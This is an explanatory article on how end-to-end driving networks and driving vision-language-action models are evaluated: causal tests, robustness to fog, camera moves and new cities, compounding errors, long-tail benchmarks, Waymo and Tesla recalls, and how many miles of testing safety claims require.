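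The test covered ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose vision-language models. Most questions were yes-or-no and the rest had four options, so guessing would score 45.8%. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%, and four driving models scored below chance. On yes-or-no questions that tested whether a model would wrongly attribute the car's behaviour to a distractor, half of the driving models got fewer than a quarter right.

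For 1,000 questions, the researchers also made a reference path showing how the car should drive if the scene were different. They described the change to each model in words and measured how far the model's path was from the reference. The table shows the top two models, two others with informative paths, and the four that scored below chance.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Path error, original scene (m) | Path error, described intervention (m) | Paths that barely changed (%) |
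|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6 | 1.79 | 3.46 | Not reported |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3 | 1.27 | 5.69 | 23.0 |
| ORION | 57.3 | 8.10 | 7.88 | 98.7 |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9 | 0.68 | 2.90 | 42.0 |
| WiseAD | 39.4 | 2.91 | 1.97 | 17.5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9 | 1.31 | 2.70 | 34.0 |
| SimLingo | 34.0 | 4.65 | 5.07 | 80.4 |
| OmniDrive | 24.1 | 5.39 | 4.51 | 46.7 |

UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths in the original scenes but ranked seventh on the questions. WiseAD, one of the four models that scored below chance, adapted its path best, moving it meaningfully in the right direction in 48.7% of cases, compared with 20.1% for the next best model. Across all 13 models, the correlation between path error in the original scenes and correct answers was −0.1. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link in either direction.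 The individual results show more clearly that a model can plan accurate paths without answering causal questions well, and vice versa.

A model can score below chance for reasons other than getting causes backwards. The scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong, and ORION got none of the multiple-choice questions right, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to its output format. Training can also damage a model's ability to answer questions without changing how it drives. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points below the general-purpose model it was based on. The researchers suspect that rewarding consistency between text and path caused the drop, but they compared only three reward designs and did not retrain any model to check.

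The path test has a more serious limitation. The models received text saying that the light had turned red, while the camera images still showed it green. A network that relies on its cameras would rightly leave its path unchanged. The reference paths are also synthetic, because nobody can observe what the human driver would have done. The results therefore show that most of these models can't turn a described change into a suitable path, but not how they would react to a light that actually turned red.

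A smaller masking test supports this reading. In one scene, where the car was accelerating through a green light, the researchers replaced the reasoning of four models with five incompatible versions, including an emergency stop and left and right turns. With camera images available, the replacements had no visible effect on any path. With the images hidden, OpenREAD's paths began to follow the text, while Alpamayo-1.5's still did not. A single scene can show that the text is sometimes irrelevant to the path, but it can't show how often this happens.

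### Does training on counterfactuals teach causes?

If models are poor at causal questions, developers could train them on text about what would have happened under different circumstances. Oh and Lee tested this in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026). They trained five small vision-language models on dashcam videos, many of them showing accidents, to choose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed. One version of each model also learned to write a counterfactual before deciding, for example that the collision would not have happened if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal.

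The counterfactual text made the models more cautious. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, improved from 21.7% to 45.7% correct on videos where the car should stop, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% on videos where it should keep its speed. Its overall accuracy, weighted by the number of videos of each kind, hardly changed, from about 45% to 43%. The model chose to stop more often but did not get better at identifying when it should. The shift toward caution persisted after reinforcement learning.

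Oh and Lee then removed objects from the frames before each accident and counted how often the decision changed. If a model responds to causes, removing the object that caused the accident should change its decision most often.

| What they removed | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no counterfactuals | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with counterfactuals | VideoLLaMA2-7B, no counterfactuals | VideoLLaMA2-7B, with counterfactuals |
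|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the accident | 45.7% | 52.4% | 43.4% | 50.8% |
| Irrelevant object | 45.7% | 54.6% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| Patch of background | 45.8% | 51.9% | 41.4% | 51.3% |

People who watched the edited videos changed their decisions mainly when the cause had been removed. The models changed theirs about equally often whatever had been removed, with or without counterfactual training. Removing a patch of background had nearly the same effect, so much of the change may come from the editing itself or from randomness in the models' answers.

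Two further tests support the same conclusion. On ordinary videos without accidents, Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual training chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time. This rose to 72% when the researchers inserted text about a hazard, and to 79% when they inserted harmless text. On nuScenes scenes where the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways, a planner trained with counterfactuals did so in 5.6% of cases, compared with 18.9% for one trained without them. Most of that data set is straight driving, so steering less can lower the average path error and look like better reasoning.

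These models have one to seven billion parameters. An AI model wrote their training labels, and a human check found 86% of the labels usable. The study shows why a developer can't use safer-looking decisions as evidence that a model responds to causes, though it doesn't establish that larger models would behave like these.

### Changing the scene instead of the words

A more direct test is to change what the network's sensors receive and compare the paths it plans before and after. Li, Chan and Chen (2020) ran an early version of this test in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*. They trained a network to predict "go" or "stop" from real driving video. When it predicted "stop", they removed one road user at a time and took the one whose removal most favoured "go" to be the cause. The result matched the reason given by human labels in 93% of traffic-jam cases, but in only 36% of cases with a crossing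 pedestrian. In Waymo's later CausalAgents test, researchers deleted road users that people had judged irrelevant, and the forecasts of motion-prediction models changed anyway. Both tests predate today's end-to-end networks, but the same method can be used on them.

Such tests are easier to control in a simulator. Engineers can run the scene with the parked van twice, once with a pedestrian stepping out and once without, while keeping the lighting, traffic and random numbers the same. If the car brakes only when the pedestrian is there, the pedestrian caused the braking in that scene. The engineers can then repaint the van, which should not change how the car drives. Comparing recorded drives gives less direct evidence, because two recordings always differ in more than one way.

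This evidence applies to real driving only to the extent that the edits are realistic. A network may react to the smudge left where an object was removed, so testers need a control edit, such as removing a patch of empty road. An edit can also make the scene implausible, for example by deleting a pedestrian but leaving the car in the next lane that had stopped for them. Rendered images can change a network's behaviour too, as they may have done in the simulated tests of Alpamayo-1.5.

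Testers also have to choose what to change. Li, Chan and Chen describe a car that has stopped behind another at a red light. If testers only remove the car in front or only turn the light green, the car stays stopped because the other reason to stop remains. A tester who changed one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing combinations solves this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty objects give 190 pairs and more than a million subsets.

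Some of the choices are disputable. *CausalDriveBench* classes a parked van as a distractor if the driver passed it without reacting. But a careful driver might slow down because the van could hide someone, and a test that required the same path with or without the van would count this caution as an error. Tests also can't reveal a dependence on a factor that nobody thought to vary, such as a light on the dashboard.

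### Evidence for cases, not a guarantee

An assurance case could use such tests to support a claim such as "In 500 simulated scenes with a parked van, the car braked when a pedestrian stepped out, and did not brake when only the van's colour changed." This causal evidence is stronger than a good average score because it rules out the van as the reason for braking in those scenes. A guarantee would have to cover every factor in every scene in the ODD. Extending the result that far requires a separate argument that the 500 scenes represent the rest, which the tests can't provide.

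Engineers can guarantee that a network won't respond to an irrelevant signal if they keep that signal out of its inputs. A network that never receives the dashboard light can't brake because of it, provided that no other input carries the same information. This works for a separate signal or a region they can mask, but not for the colour of a van, which reaches the network through the same pixels as the van itself. No comparable method guarantees that the network will respond to a real cause, such as a pedestrian. It can receive the pedestrian's image, or even a correct label, and still plan a path that ignores the pedestrian.

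## What happens when conditions differ from the training data?

The 500 simulated scenes with the parked van might all take place in daylight, with one car model, in one city. A developer who then moves the front camera or sells the car abroad changes conditions that those tests held fixed. This kind of change, called a domain shift, can affect hours of uneventful driving, whereas a rare input, such as a horse on a sunny high street, can appear in conditions well covered by the training data.

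Four kinds of domain shift matter for driving networks:

- Appearance: the street is the same, but it looks different at night, in fog or through a dirty lens.
- Sensors: a taller car model carries the camera a metre higher, so a pedestrian at the same distance appears in a different part of the image.
- Road layout and customs: traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston. Most of the United States allows a right turn at a red light after a stop, while Britain allows no turn on red at all.
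- The network's own errors: the car drifts half a metre wide, and the next camera frame shows the road from a position the expert drivers never took.

Let $o$ be what the sensors record and $a$ the right action. Fog, a new camera and the network's own errors mainly change $p(o)$, how often each observation occurs. Different driving customs can also change $p(a \mid o)$, the right action for the same observation, so a network could detect everything at a foreign junction correctly and still take the wrong action.

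### Fog, dirt and missing cameras

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used software to degrade the camera images from real nuScenes drives, then ran six end-to-end planners on the degraded images in open loop. The table gives the percentage of planned paths that collided for four of the planners at the most severe degradation setting.

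| Planner | Clean images | Random noise | Fog | Snow | Changed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 1.61 | 5.13 | 5.38 | 6.58 | 2.42 |
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Fog barely affected UniAD but more than tripled ST-P3's collisions, so a result for one network is weak evidence about another. Collisions can also rise sharply with almost no change in average path error. In snow, CoIRL-AD's error rose only from 0.63 to 0.64 metres, while its collision rate nearly tripled. Averages can also obscure brief, sharp mistakes. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), two ways of disturbing the camera gave the same average squared error (0.65), but the largest deviation was 2.96 under one and 5.25 under the other.

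Losing cameras causes similar harm. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) introduces a planner called BridgeAD and tests it on nuScenes, also in open loop. With only the front camera, its path error rose from 0.59 to 0.68 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 0.22%. With blank images, they rose to 2.76 metres and 1.83%.

Dirt and low sun usually hide one part of the view. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, tested whether it matters which part. They took 688 nuScenes scenes with a road user in the car's path and added a dark smear to the front camera image, either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the image. On clean images, 16.1% of AutoVLA's five-second plans hit the road user, mostly because the plan continued into a stationary car that the human driver had stopped behind. The smear over the road user raised the collision rate to 20.9%. With the smear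 on the far side, the rate was 16.9%, and the difference from clean images was within the noise. In 92% of the scenes where only the smear over the road user led to a collision, the plan made with that smear covered more distance than the plan made from the clean image, as if the hidden part of the road were empty.

Another VLA, Qwen-Drive, shortened its plan by about a metre when the smear covered the hazard, and its collision rate hardly changed. That is closer to what a careful driver would do. But artificial fog raised its collision rate from 2.4% to about 11%. On a second set of about 600 scenes, fog had no significant effect on either model, so the fog result depends heavily on which scenes are tested. The smear result depended less on the scenes. In real night recordings, covering the hazard instead of the far side raised the collision rate by 4.4 percentage points for AutoVLA and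 9.0 for Qwen-Drive.

Both teams also tried repairs that need no retraining. Guo and Song replaced damaged parts of the image with the last clean frame, which cut AutoVLA's collisions under the smear from 21.0% to 16.0%. In their tests that frame was two seconds old, so it would not show a pedestrian who had stepped out since. A car at 40 km/h covers 22 metres in that time.

Fang and colleagues instead let the network adjust about one in ten thousand of its parameters as it drives, based partly on how closely its earlier plan matched the car's actual path. On average, this prevented 30% of the extra collisions caused by noise. A variant that relied only on this comparison reduced UniAD's path error but slightly increased its collisions. The method also creates a problem for an assurance case, because the network on the road is no longer exactly the one the developer tested.

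All of these experiments test only a few levels of damage, so they do not prove how a network will behave on every image within a given range of fog or darkness.

### Moving the camera

A manufacturer that puts one network into several car models has to mount the cameras in different places. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, using nuScenes drives that software had re-rendered from new camera positions. The tests were open-loop, and the table shows path errors in metres.

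| Planner | Original position | Tilted 10° | Raised 1 m | Lowered 0.7 m | Moved 1 m forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

World4Drive was the most accurate of these planners with the original cameras and by far the worst after two of the moves. Hashimoto and colleagues investigated the forward move using their own model, which extends World4Drive and whose error rose from 0.49 to 6.61 metres. Both models use the known position of each camera to work out where every pixel lies in three-dimensional space. When the researchers kept the new images but gave the model the old camera positions, the error fell to 0.51 metres. The error therefore came mainly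 from the new position values rather than the new images. The model had been trained with only one set of camera positions, so the correct new values were outside its training data.

VR-Drive was the most robust because its developers trained it on views rendered from many camera positions. This method works for shifts that a developer can foresee and simulate.

### Driving in a new city

Transfer between cities is harder to measure. *RoCA* (2025) trained SparseDrive on Boston drives and tested it on Singapore drives in open loop. Adding the RoCA method, without adapting the model to Singapore, reduced path error from 0.544 to 0.492 metres and the collision rate from 0.114% to 0.096%. These figures compare two methods in the new city, so they don't show how much the change of city reduced performance. Both figures are also small partly because a model can score well on nuScenes by continuing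 the car's current motion.

Closed-loop tests show larger losses. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested networks under different conditions in the VISTA simulator. When only one condition changed, performance dropped by about 31% from rural to urban roads, about the same from day to night, about 10% with different types of road users, and about 7% in light rain. Changing the season and time of day together often reduced performance by more than the sum of the two separate losses.

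*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted driving models trained in Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh through practice in simulation, using the same reward function for every city. The adapted models did substantially better than the originals. This is encouraging because nobody had to record local drivers, but it also means that the original models had lost a good deal of performance in the new cities.

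A new city changes many things at once. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolates single changes with 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one adds an unfamiliar element, such as a new kind of obstacle or a completely blocked road. The success rate of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8%. The success rate of a rule-based driver that the researchers had extended to handle the new scenes fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the routes were passable.

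Better perception would not have prevented all of these failures. PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, still fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. On one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle in its way but still planned to drive on at full speed.

### Do large fleets and foundation models solve the problem?

The best evidence that driving networks can handle unfamiliar conditions comes from foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad collections of images and often text. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* also tested driving networks that use features from three such models (BLIP-2, CLIP and DINO). These networks scored between 84% and 89% in unfamiliar conditions. When three conditions changed at once, they stayed above 85%, while networks without such features fell below 50%. Training on driving data from more than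 one environment also raised the score on unfamiliar urban roads from 60.6% to 70.1%, though scores in familiar conditions fell slightly.

Developers report the same on real roads. Elluswamy said that Tesla's software drove in China before the company had Chinese training data, which suggests that the network had not merely memorised American streets. This is evidence that transfer is possible, but a safety argument would also require data on how often drivers took over, on which roads, and how this compared with the rate at home by the same definition. It would also have to account for anything the developer had changed for the new country, such as maps or rules for local signs.

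When a person supervises the car, such reports reveal less about what the network would have done after a mistake, because a driver who takes over after a poor lane change, for example, puts the car back into a familiar position.

### How small errors grow

Imitation learning measures mistakes along the expert's own drives. Suppose that in those situations the network picks a wrong action with probability $e$ at each step, and that a drive lasts $T$ steps. Until its first mistake, the network is still in situations that the expert visited, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $e$. That mistake may take the car somewhere the expert never went, where the training says nothing about how it will behave. In the worst case, every step from then on is bad. Adding up the possibilities gives

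$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bad steps}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; T^2 e$$

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the $T^2e$ bound in 2010. The bound improves if the expert labels the situations the network itself reaches, as in DAgger. If the error rate in those situations is still $e$, the expected number of bad steps over $T$ steps is at most $Te$.

With $e = 0.001$ and ten decisions a second, one minute of driving has $T = 600$ steps. The bound is 360 bad steps for plain imitation and 0.6 with the expert's corrections. The bound of 360 is loose. A network with exactly this error rate has a 55% chance of driving the full minute without a mistake, and if it never recovered from its first mistake, it would average about 149 bad steps. After 100 seconds, the $T^2e$ bound exceeds the number of steps in the drive and becomes uninformative. The bound of 0.6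 is also limited, because it counts disagreements with the expert regardless of severity, and a single disagreement can be enough for the car to hit someone.

Quadratic growth is a worst case. If the car gets back to a familiar position within $k$ steps of each mistake, the total number of bad steps is roughly $kTe$, which is 12 for a recovery time of two seconds.

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed another way to avoid the square. They directly bounded $p$, the probability that the network departs from the expert anywhere in the drive, for networks trained to assign high probability to the expert's recorded actions. This gives a tighter bound than adding up the chance of a mistake over all the steps, as the derivation above does. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the network can represent that behaviour exactly, the bound on $p$ shrinks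 with the number of recorded drives and need not grow with their length. The expected cost is then at most $Tp$, which grows only in proportion to $T$. Both conditions are hard to meet in real driving, since people vary and respond to things that the sensors miss, like the siren in Spencer and colleagues' argument.

Compounding errors remain a practical problem. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports that its vision-language-action model, tested in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, sometimes changes lanes too early or too aggressively and then fails to recover safely. This is likely because its training data are mostly expert driving and contain few mistakes to recover from.

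### Why open-loop scores miss this

Errors cannot build up in an open-loop test. *Bridging Past and Future* lists open-loop error beside closed-loop success on Bench2Drive, in simulation.

| Planner | Open-loop path error (m) | Closed-loop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.71 | 22.73 |
| UniAD | 0.73 | 16.36 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 15.00 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 33.08 |
| TCP, path version | 1.70 | 30.00 |

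TCP's error is more than twice UniAD's, yet TCP succeeds on nearly twice as many routes. DriveAdapter and TCP had extra help in training from an expert model's internal features, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of design.

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* reports an experiment that varied only how much spatial detail reached the planner. Masking the edges of the scene and merging neighbouring patches raised closed-loop success from 36% to 57%, while open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 metres to 1.43. The researchers suspect that the more detailed version had memorised visual landmarks.

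Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, looked for the cause by running planners trained in open loop inside a closed-loop simulator. Part of the loss came from the simulator's unfamiliar images. Adjusting the latent features recovered much of that part, but most of the loss remained. Open-loop training scores a whole planned path as if the car would follow it to the end and other traffic would not react. In use, the car follows only a short stretch before planning again, and other drivers do react. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than a single planned path. Correcting for these effects improved closed-loop performance by up to 22%.

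Faults in a closed-loop test can also distort the comparison. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found errors in Bench2Drive that can misrepresent how a model drives. They demonstrated corrections to the benchmark's navigation on the UniAD and VAD models.

### Can the car tell when conditions are unfamiliar?

A car that recognised unfamiliar conditions could slow down or hand over control. A detector of such conditions computes a score for each observation and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score might be the distance between the current latent features and those from training, or the disagreement between several networks trained on the same data. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

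Guo and Song's repair includes a narrower detector that looks for damaged parts of an image. It compares each block with the last clean frame and looks for areas that have turned white or lost their texture. It flagged 82% of the area affected by a smear, 68% for fog, 47% for strong glare and none for rain. The glare figure understates the detector's performance because glare slightly changes nearly every pixel. Missing the rain mattered little because rain hardly affected AutoVLA's collisions. False alarms were common, with the detector flagging more than 2% of the image in 60% of clean frames. Making it more sensitive to lost texture improved its match with the foggy area but raised the average flagged share of a clean image from 5.7% to 22.7%.

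Even a detector that is wrong on only 1% of clean frames raises six false alarms a minute at ten frames a second. Waiting for several alarms in a row before reacting would reduce these, but a car at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres in each half-second of waiting.

Using the network's own confidence as the score has a different weakness, because a network can be confident and wrong. *Fail2Drive* includes a wall across the road that, in four out of five cases, shows a full-size picture of a road. The four strongest models went from nearly perfect scores to zero. SimLingo planned a path along the printed road and correctly identified a car in the picture. Only depth distinguished the picture from an ordinary driving scene, but TransFuser++, which has a laser sensor that measures depth, also hit the wall.

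Sometimes conditions change without making the image unusual. A red light where the law forbids turning may look the same as one where the law allows it. Ullrich and colleagues point out that the right speed outside a school can depend on whether it is a weekday or a holiday. In these cases $p(a \mid o)$ has changed while $o$ has not, so no detector that scores only the image can detect the change. For anticipated differences, a developer can supply the missing fact from a map or calendar, or limit the ODD to one country and enforce the limit by satellite positioning.

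## How does the network behave on rare inputs, and how much testing would reveal it?

Even if a car drives only in one country and in good weather, anything can turn up on the road. A horse may wander along the high street, a scooter may fall off a lorry, or a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. Ordinary driving gives developers little basis for predicting what the network will do in such situations, and the rarer the situation, the more miles they need to drive to find out.

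### Why training leaves rare cases open

Take a tiny driving model that computes how hard to brake as a weighted sum of features of the scene, $w \cdot x$. Training adjusts each weight $w_j$ in proportion to the slope of the average squared error:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - a_i)\, x_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the expert's braking in example $i$, and $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in that example. Suppose feature $j$ represents a horse and no recording contains one. Every term in the sum is then zero, and $w_j$ keeps the random value it had before training. Two copies of the model that started from different random values could match the recordings equally well, yet one might brake for a horse and the other speed up. If the developers also shrink unused weights towards zero, as many do, both copies would ignore the horse.

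In a real network, a horse activates a mixture of features learned from other things, perhaps cyclists, dogs and brown vans, because the network has no separate horse feature. The mixture may well produce sensible braking, since slowing for a large moving object is usually right, but nobody chose the mixture and the recordings hardly constrain it.

A few recordings of horses would help only slightly, because training minimises the average error over all the data. Suppose rare situations make up 0.03% of the data and the network's error on them is 20 times its error elsewhere. The average error is then only 0.6% higher than if the network handled them as well as everything else. Two training runs of the same network could easily differ by more than that. Developers can give rare examples extra weight, but only for the kinds of situation they have already recorded.

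### What long-tail benchmarks measure

The "long tail" of driving is researchers' term for the many situations that each occur rarely. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a Waymo data set of 4,021 such scenes, each 20 seconds long. They used hand-written rules and a vision-language model to search driving logs for ten kinds of scene, including construction zones, debris and people crossing in poor visibility, and put the rest in an eleventh group. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic search kept 0.1% of the miles. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the original miles.

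For each scene used in scoring, raters choose three possible five-second paths and score them from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for each safety, legal or reaction-time fault and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one path must score 6 or more. A network's own path earns the full score $s$ of a rated path if it stays close enough to it, and otherwise

$$s \times 0.1^{\,r-1}$$

where $r$ is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. At 40 km/h, the permitted distance after three seconds is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways. A path 6 metres too far along would keep about 32% of the score. The benchmark takes the best match among the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

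Xu and colleagues list these results from the public leaderboard:

| Model | How it produces a path | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language model | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | Refines random noise | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language model | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | Refines random noise | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Vision-language model | 7.99 |

An average near 8 can include many bad paths. If a network scored either 9 or the minimum of 4 in every scene, an average of 8 would mean it got the minimum in one scene out of five. Very different mistakes can also get the same score. A path that turns right where all three rated paths turn left gets a 4, and so does one that follows a path the raters gave a 2. For the pedestrian behind the van, the permitted 4 metres could be the difference between stopping in time and hitting the person. Poutine,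 the best model, was also trained by reinforcement learning with the rater score as its reward, so its lead may partly reflect training on the scoring rule.

The leaderboard comes close to showing that networks with similar test scores can behave differently on rare inputs. Across 19 submissions, average error, measured as distance from the human driver's path, was only loosely related to the rater score. WayNet had one of the lowest average errors but a much lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had a higher average error than many and a rater score near the top. A developer choosing between them by average error would have picked the network that raters considered worse. These scores are averages over the whole test, though, so they don't show how often two networks disagree on the same scene. A developer could measure that by running both networks on every scene and counting the cases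 where one brakes and the other drives on.

In a separate test by Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on the new rare-scene data raised its rater score only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22, and adding more cameras raised it to 7.30. The benchmark is open-loop, so unlike Fail2Drive it can't show whether a car would recover from a poor first reaction.

### School buses, construction zones and rail crossings

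In September 2025, Waymo robotaxis began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The cars had detected the buses and, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), slowed or stopped correctly, but then set off again too early. Waymo's software has long included features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes determined that the car was blocking the school bus and should move on.

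Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions when it filed the report, and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Waymo's explanation is specific but may be incomplete. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is examining whether the update worked, because most of the incidents came after it. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is studying incidents from January 2026 in Austin and had not determined a probable cause by September.

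The role of end-to-end training is also unclear. Waymo runs a multi-head network, but it didn't state in its recall report whether that network or a hand-written rule made the car move. Either way, a test that only checked whether the car stops for a school bus would have missed the fault.

Another recall concerned Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is a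 planning fault and the second a perception fault. The software update addressed both, so the public record doesn't show which part of the software was responsible. A recall that NHTSA acknowledged in May 2026 concerned Waymo cars that might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Until a fix was ready, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where the cars could drive.

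The evidence about Tesla and rail crossings is weaker. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) summarizes an NBC investigation in which six drivers described problems with Full Self-Driving at crossings, four of them with video. NHTSA told NBC that it had raised the matter with Tesla. That October, the agency opened a wider investigation into traffic violations. Its opening file, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most concern red traffic lights or driving into oncoming lanes, and the file mentions rail crossings only as another situation the investigation covers. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a driver's account of a car on version 14.3.7 that failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train.

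Tesla describes its current network as end-to-end, and that description probably covers version 14.3.7. NHTSA's file includes earlier versions and doesn't describe their design. Nobody has publicly established why the cars failed at the crossings. They could, for example, have missed the flashing lights, or detected them and planned to continue. Each car had a supervising driver, and the record contains only the failures that someone chose to report.

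These situations are rare per mile, but a large fleet meets them often. NHTSA used this reasoning when it opened its school-bus investigation of Waymo in October 2025. Waymo's fleet was adding about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before the one it knew about.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a network causes deaths at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and that each death is independent of the others. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

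$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million miles if there were one death.

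Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. Even with no deaths, that distance would give an upper limit of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 37% above the human rate. A fair comparison would probably take more miles, because deaths per mile are lower in American cities than on rural roads, so a city robotaxi should have to match a lower rate.

Showing that a network is better than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. If its true death rate is 20% lower, it would cause about 44 deaths in 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 at the human rate. A difference of ten is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, so after that distance the fleet would have a roughly even chance of proving the improvement.

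Testing provides evidence about injury rates sooner than about death rates because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, which reduces every mileage requirement by the same factor.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no cases at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
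| Better, if the true rate is 20% lower | 5 billion miles | 70 million miles |

Waymo says its safety data already show that its cars make the roads safer where they operate. Two hundred million miles is enough to support such a claim about injuries, provided the human drivers in the comparison use similar roads and their crashes are counted in the same way. Extending the claim to deaths also requires assuming that the network's crashes are as likely to be fatal as people's. That assumption could be wrong, because a network could avoid thousands of low-speed collisions and still, very occasionally, enter a construction zone at full speed.

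The formula also assumes that failures are independent, and a fleet running the same software violates this assumption. Seven Waymo cars entered construction lanes on a single day, and NHTSA found that several Teslas had run a red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. If failures come in groups of five, $n$ miles without a failure limits the rate of groups to $3/n$ and the rate of failures to $15/n$.

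An overall rate is even less informative about any one kind of rare input. If 0.03% of miles contain the scenes that Xu and colleagues call long-tail, 200 million miles would include about 60,000 such miles, spread across every kind of situation. A fleet would meet a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about 20 times over that distance. Even if it handled all 20 correctly, it could still have a failure rate of 14% in that situation.

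Some kinds of situation won't have come up yet. A method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance of meeting a new kind in the next mile by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of miles driven. If 100 kinds had been seen exactly once in 200 million miles, that chance would be about one in two million, and a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about one new kind a week. The estimate depends on how finely developers sort situations into kinds, but they can use it to check whether new kinds are becoming less frequent.

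### What happens to the evidence after retraining?

All of these calculations are for a fixed network. When developers retrain an end-to-end network, every parameter can change, including those that handled situations absent from the new training data. The earlier test miles came from a different function, so strictly the mileage count restarts from zero.

Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the school-bus fault. The feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses already existed and became dangerous when another part of the software changed. An update to one part can therefore weaken evidence about parts that stayed the same. After retraining a whole network, a developer cannot assume that any part is unchanged.

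The faulty release was in wide use from mid-September to early November. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 14 million miles in that time. With no deaths, that distance gives an upper limit of 21 deaths per 100 million miles, about 20 times the human rate. The same distance is enough to detect a release that causes injuries at a much higher rate than human drivers do. Fleets can therefore collect useful evidence about injuries from each release, but they have to combine data from many releases to get useful evidence about deaths.

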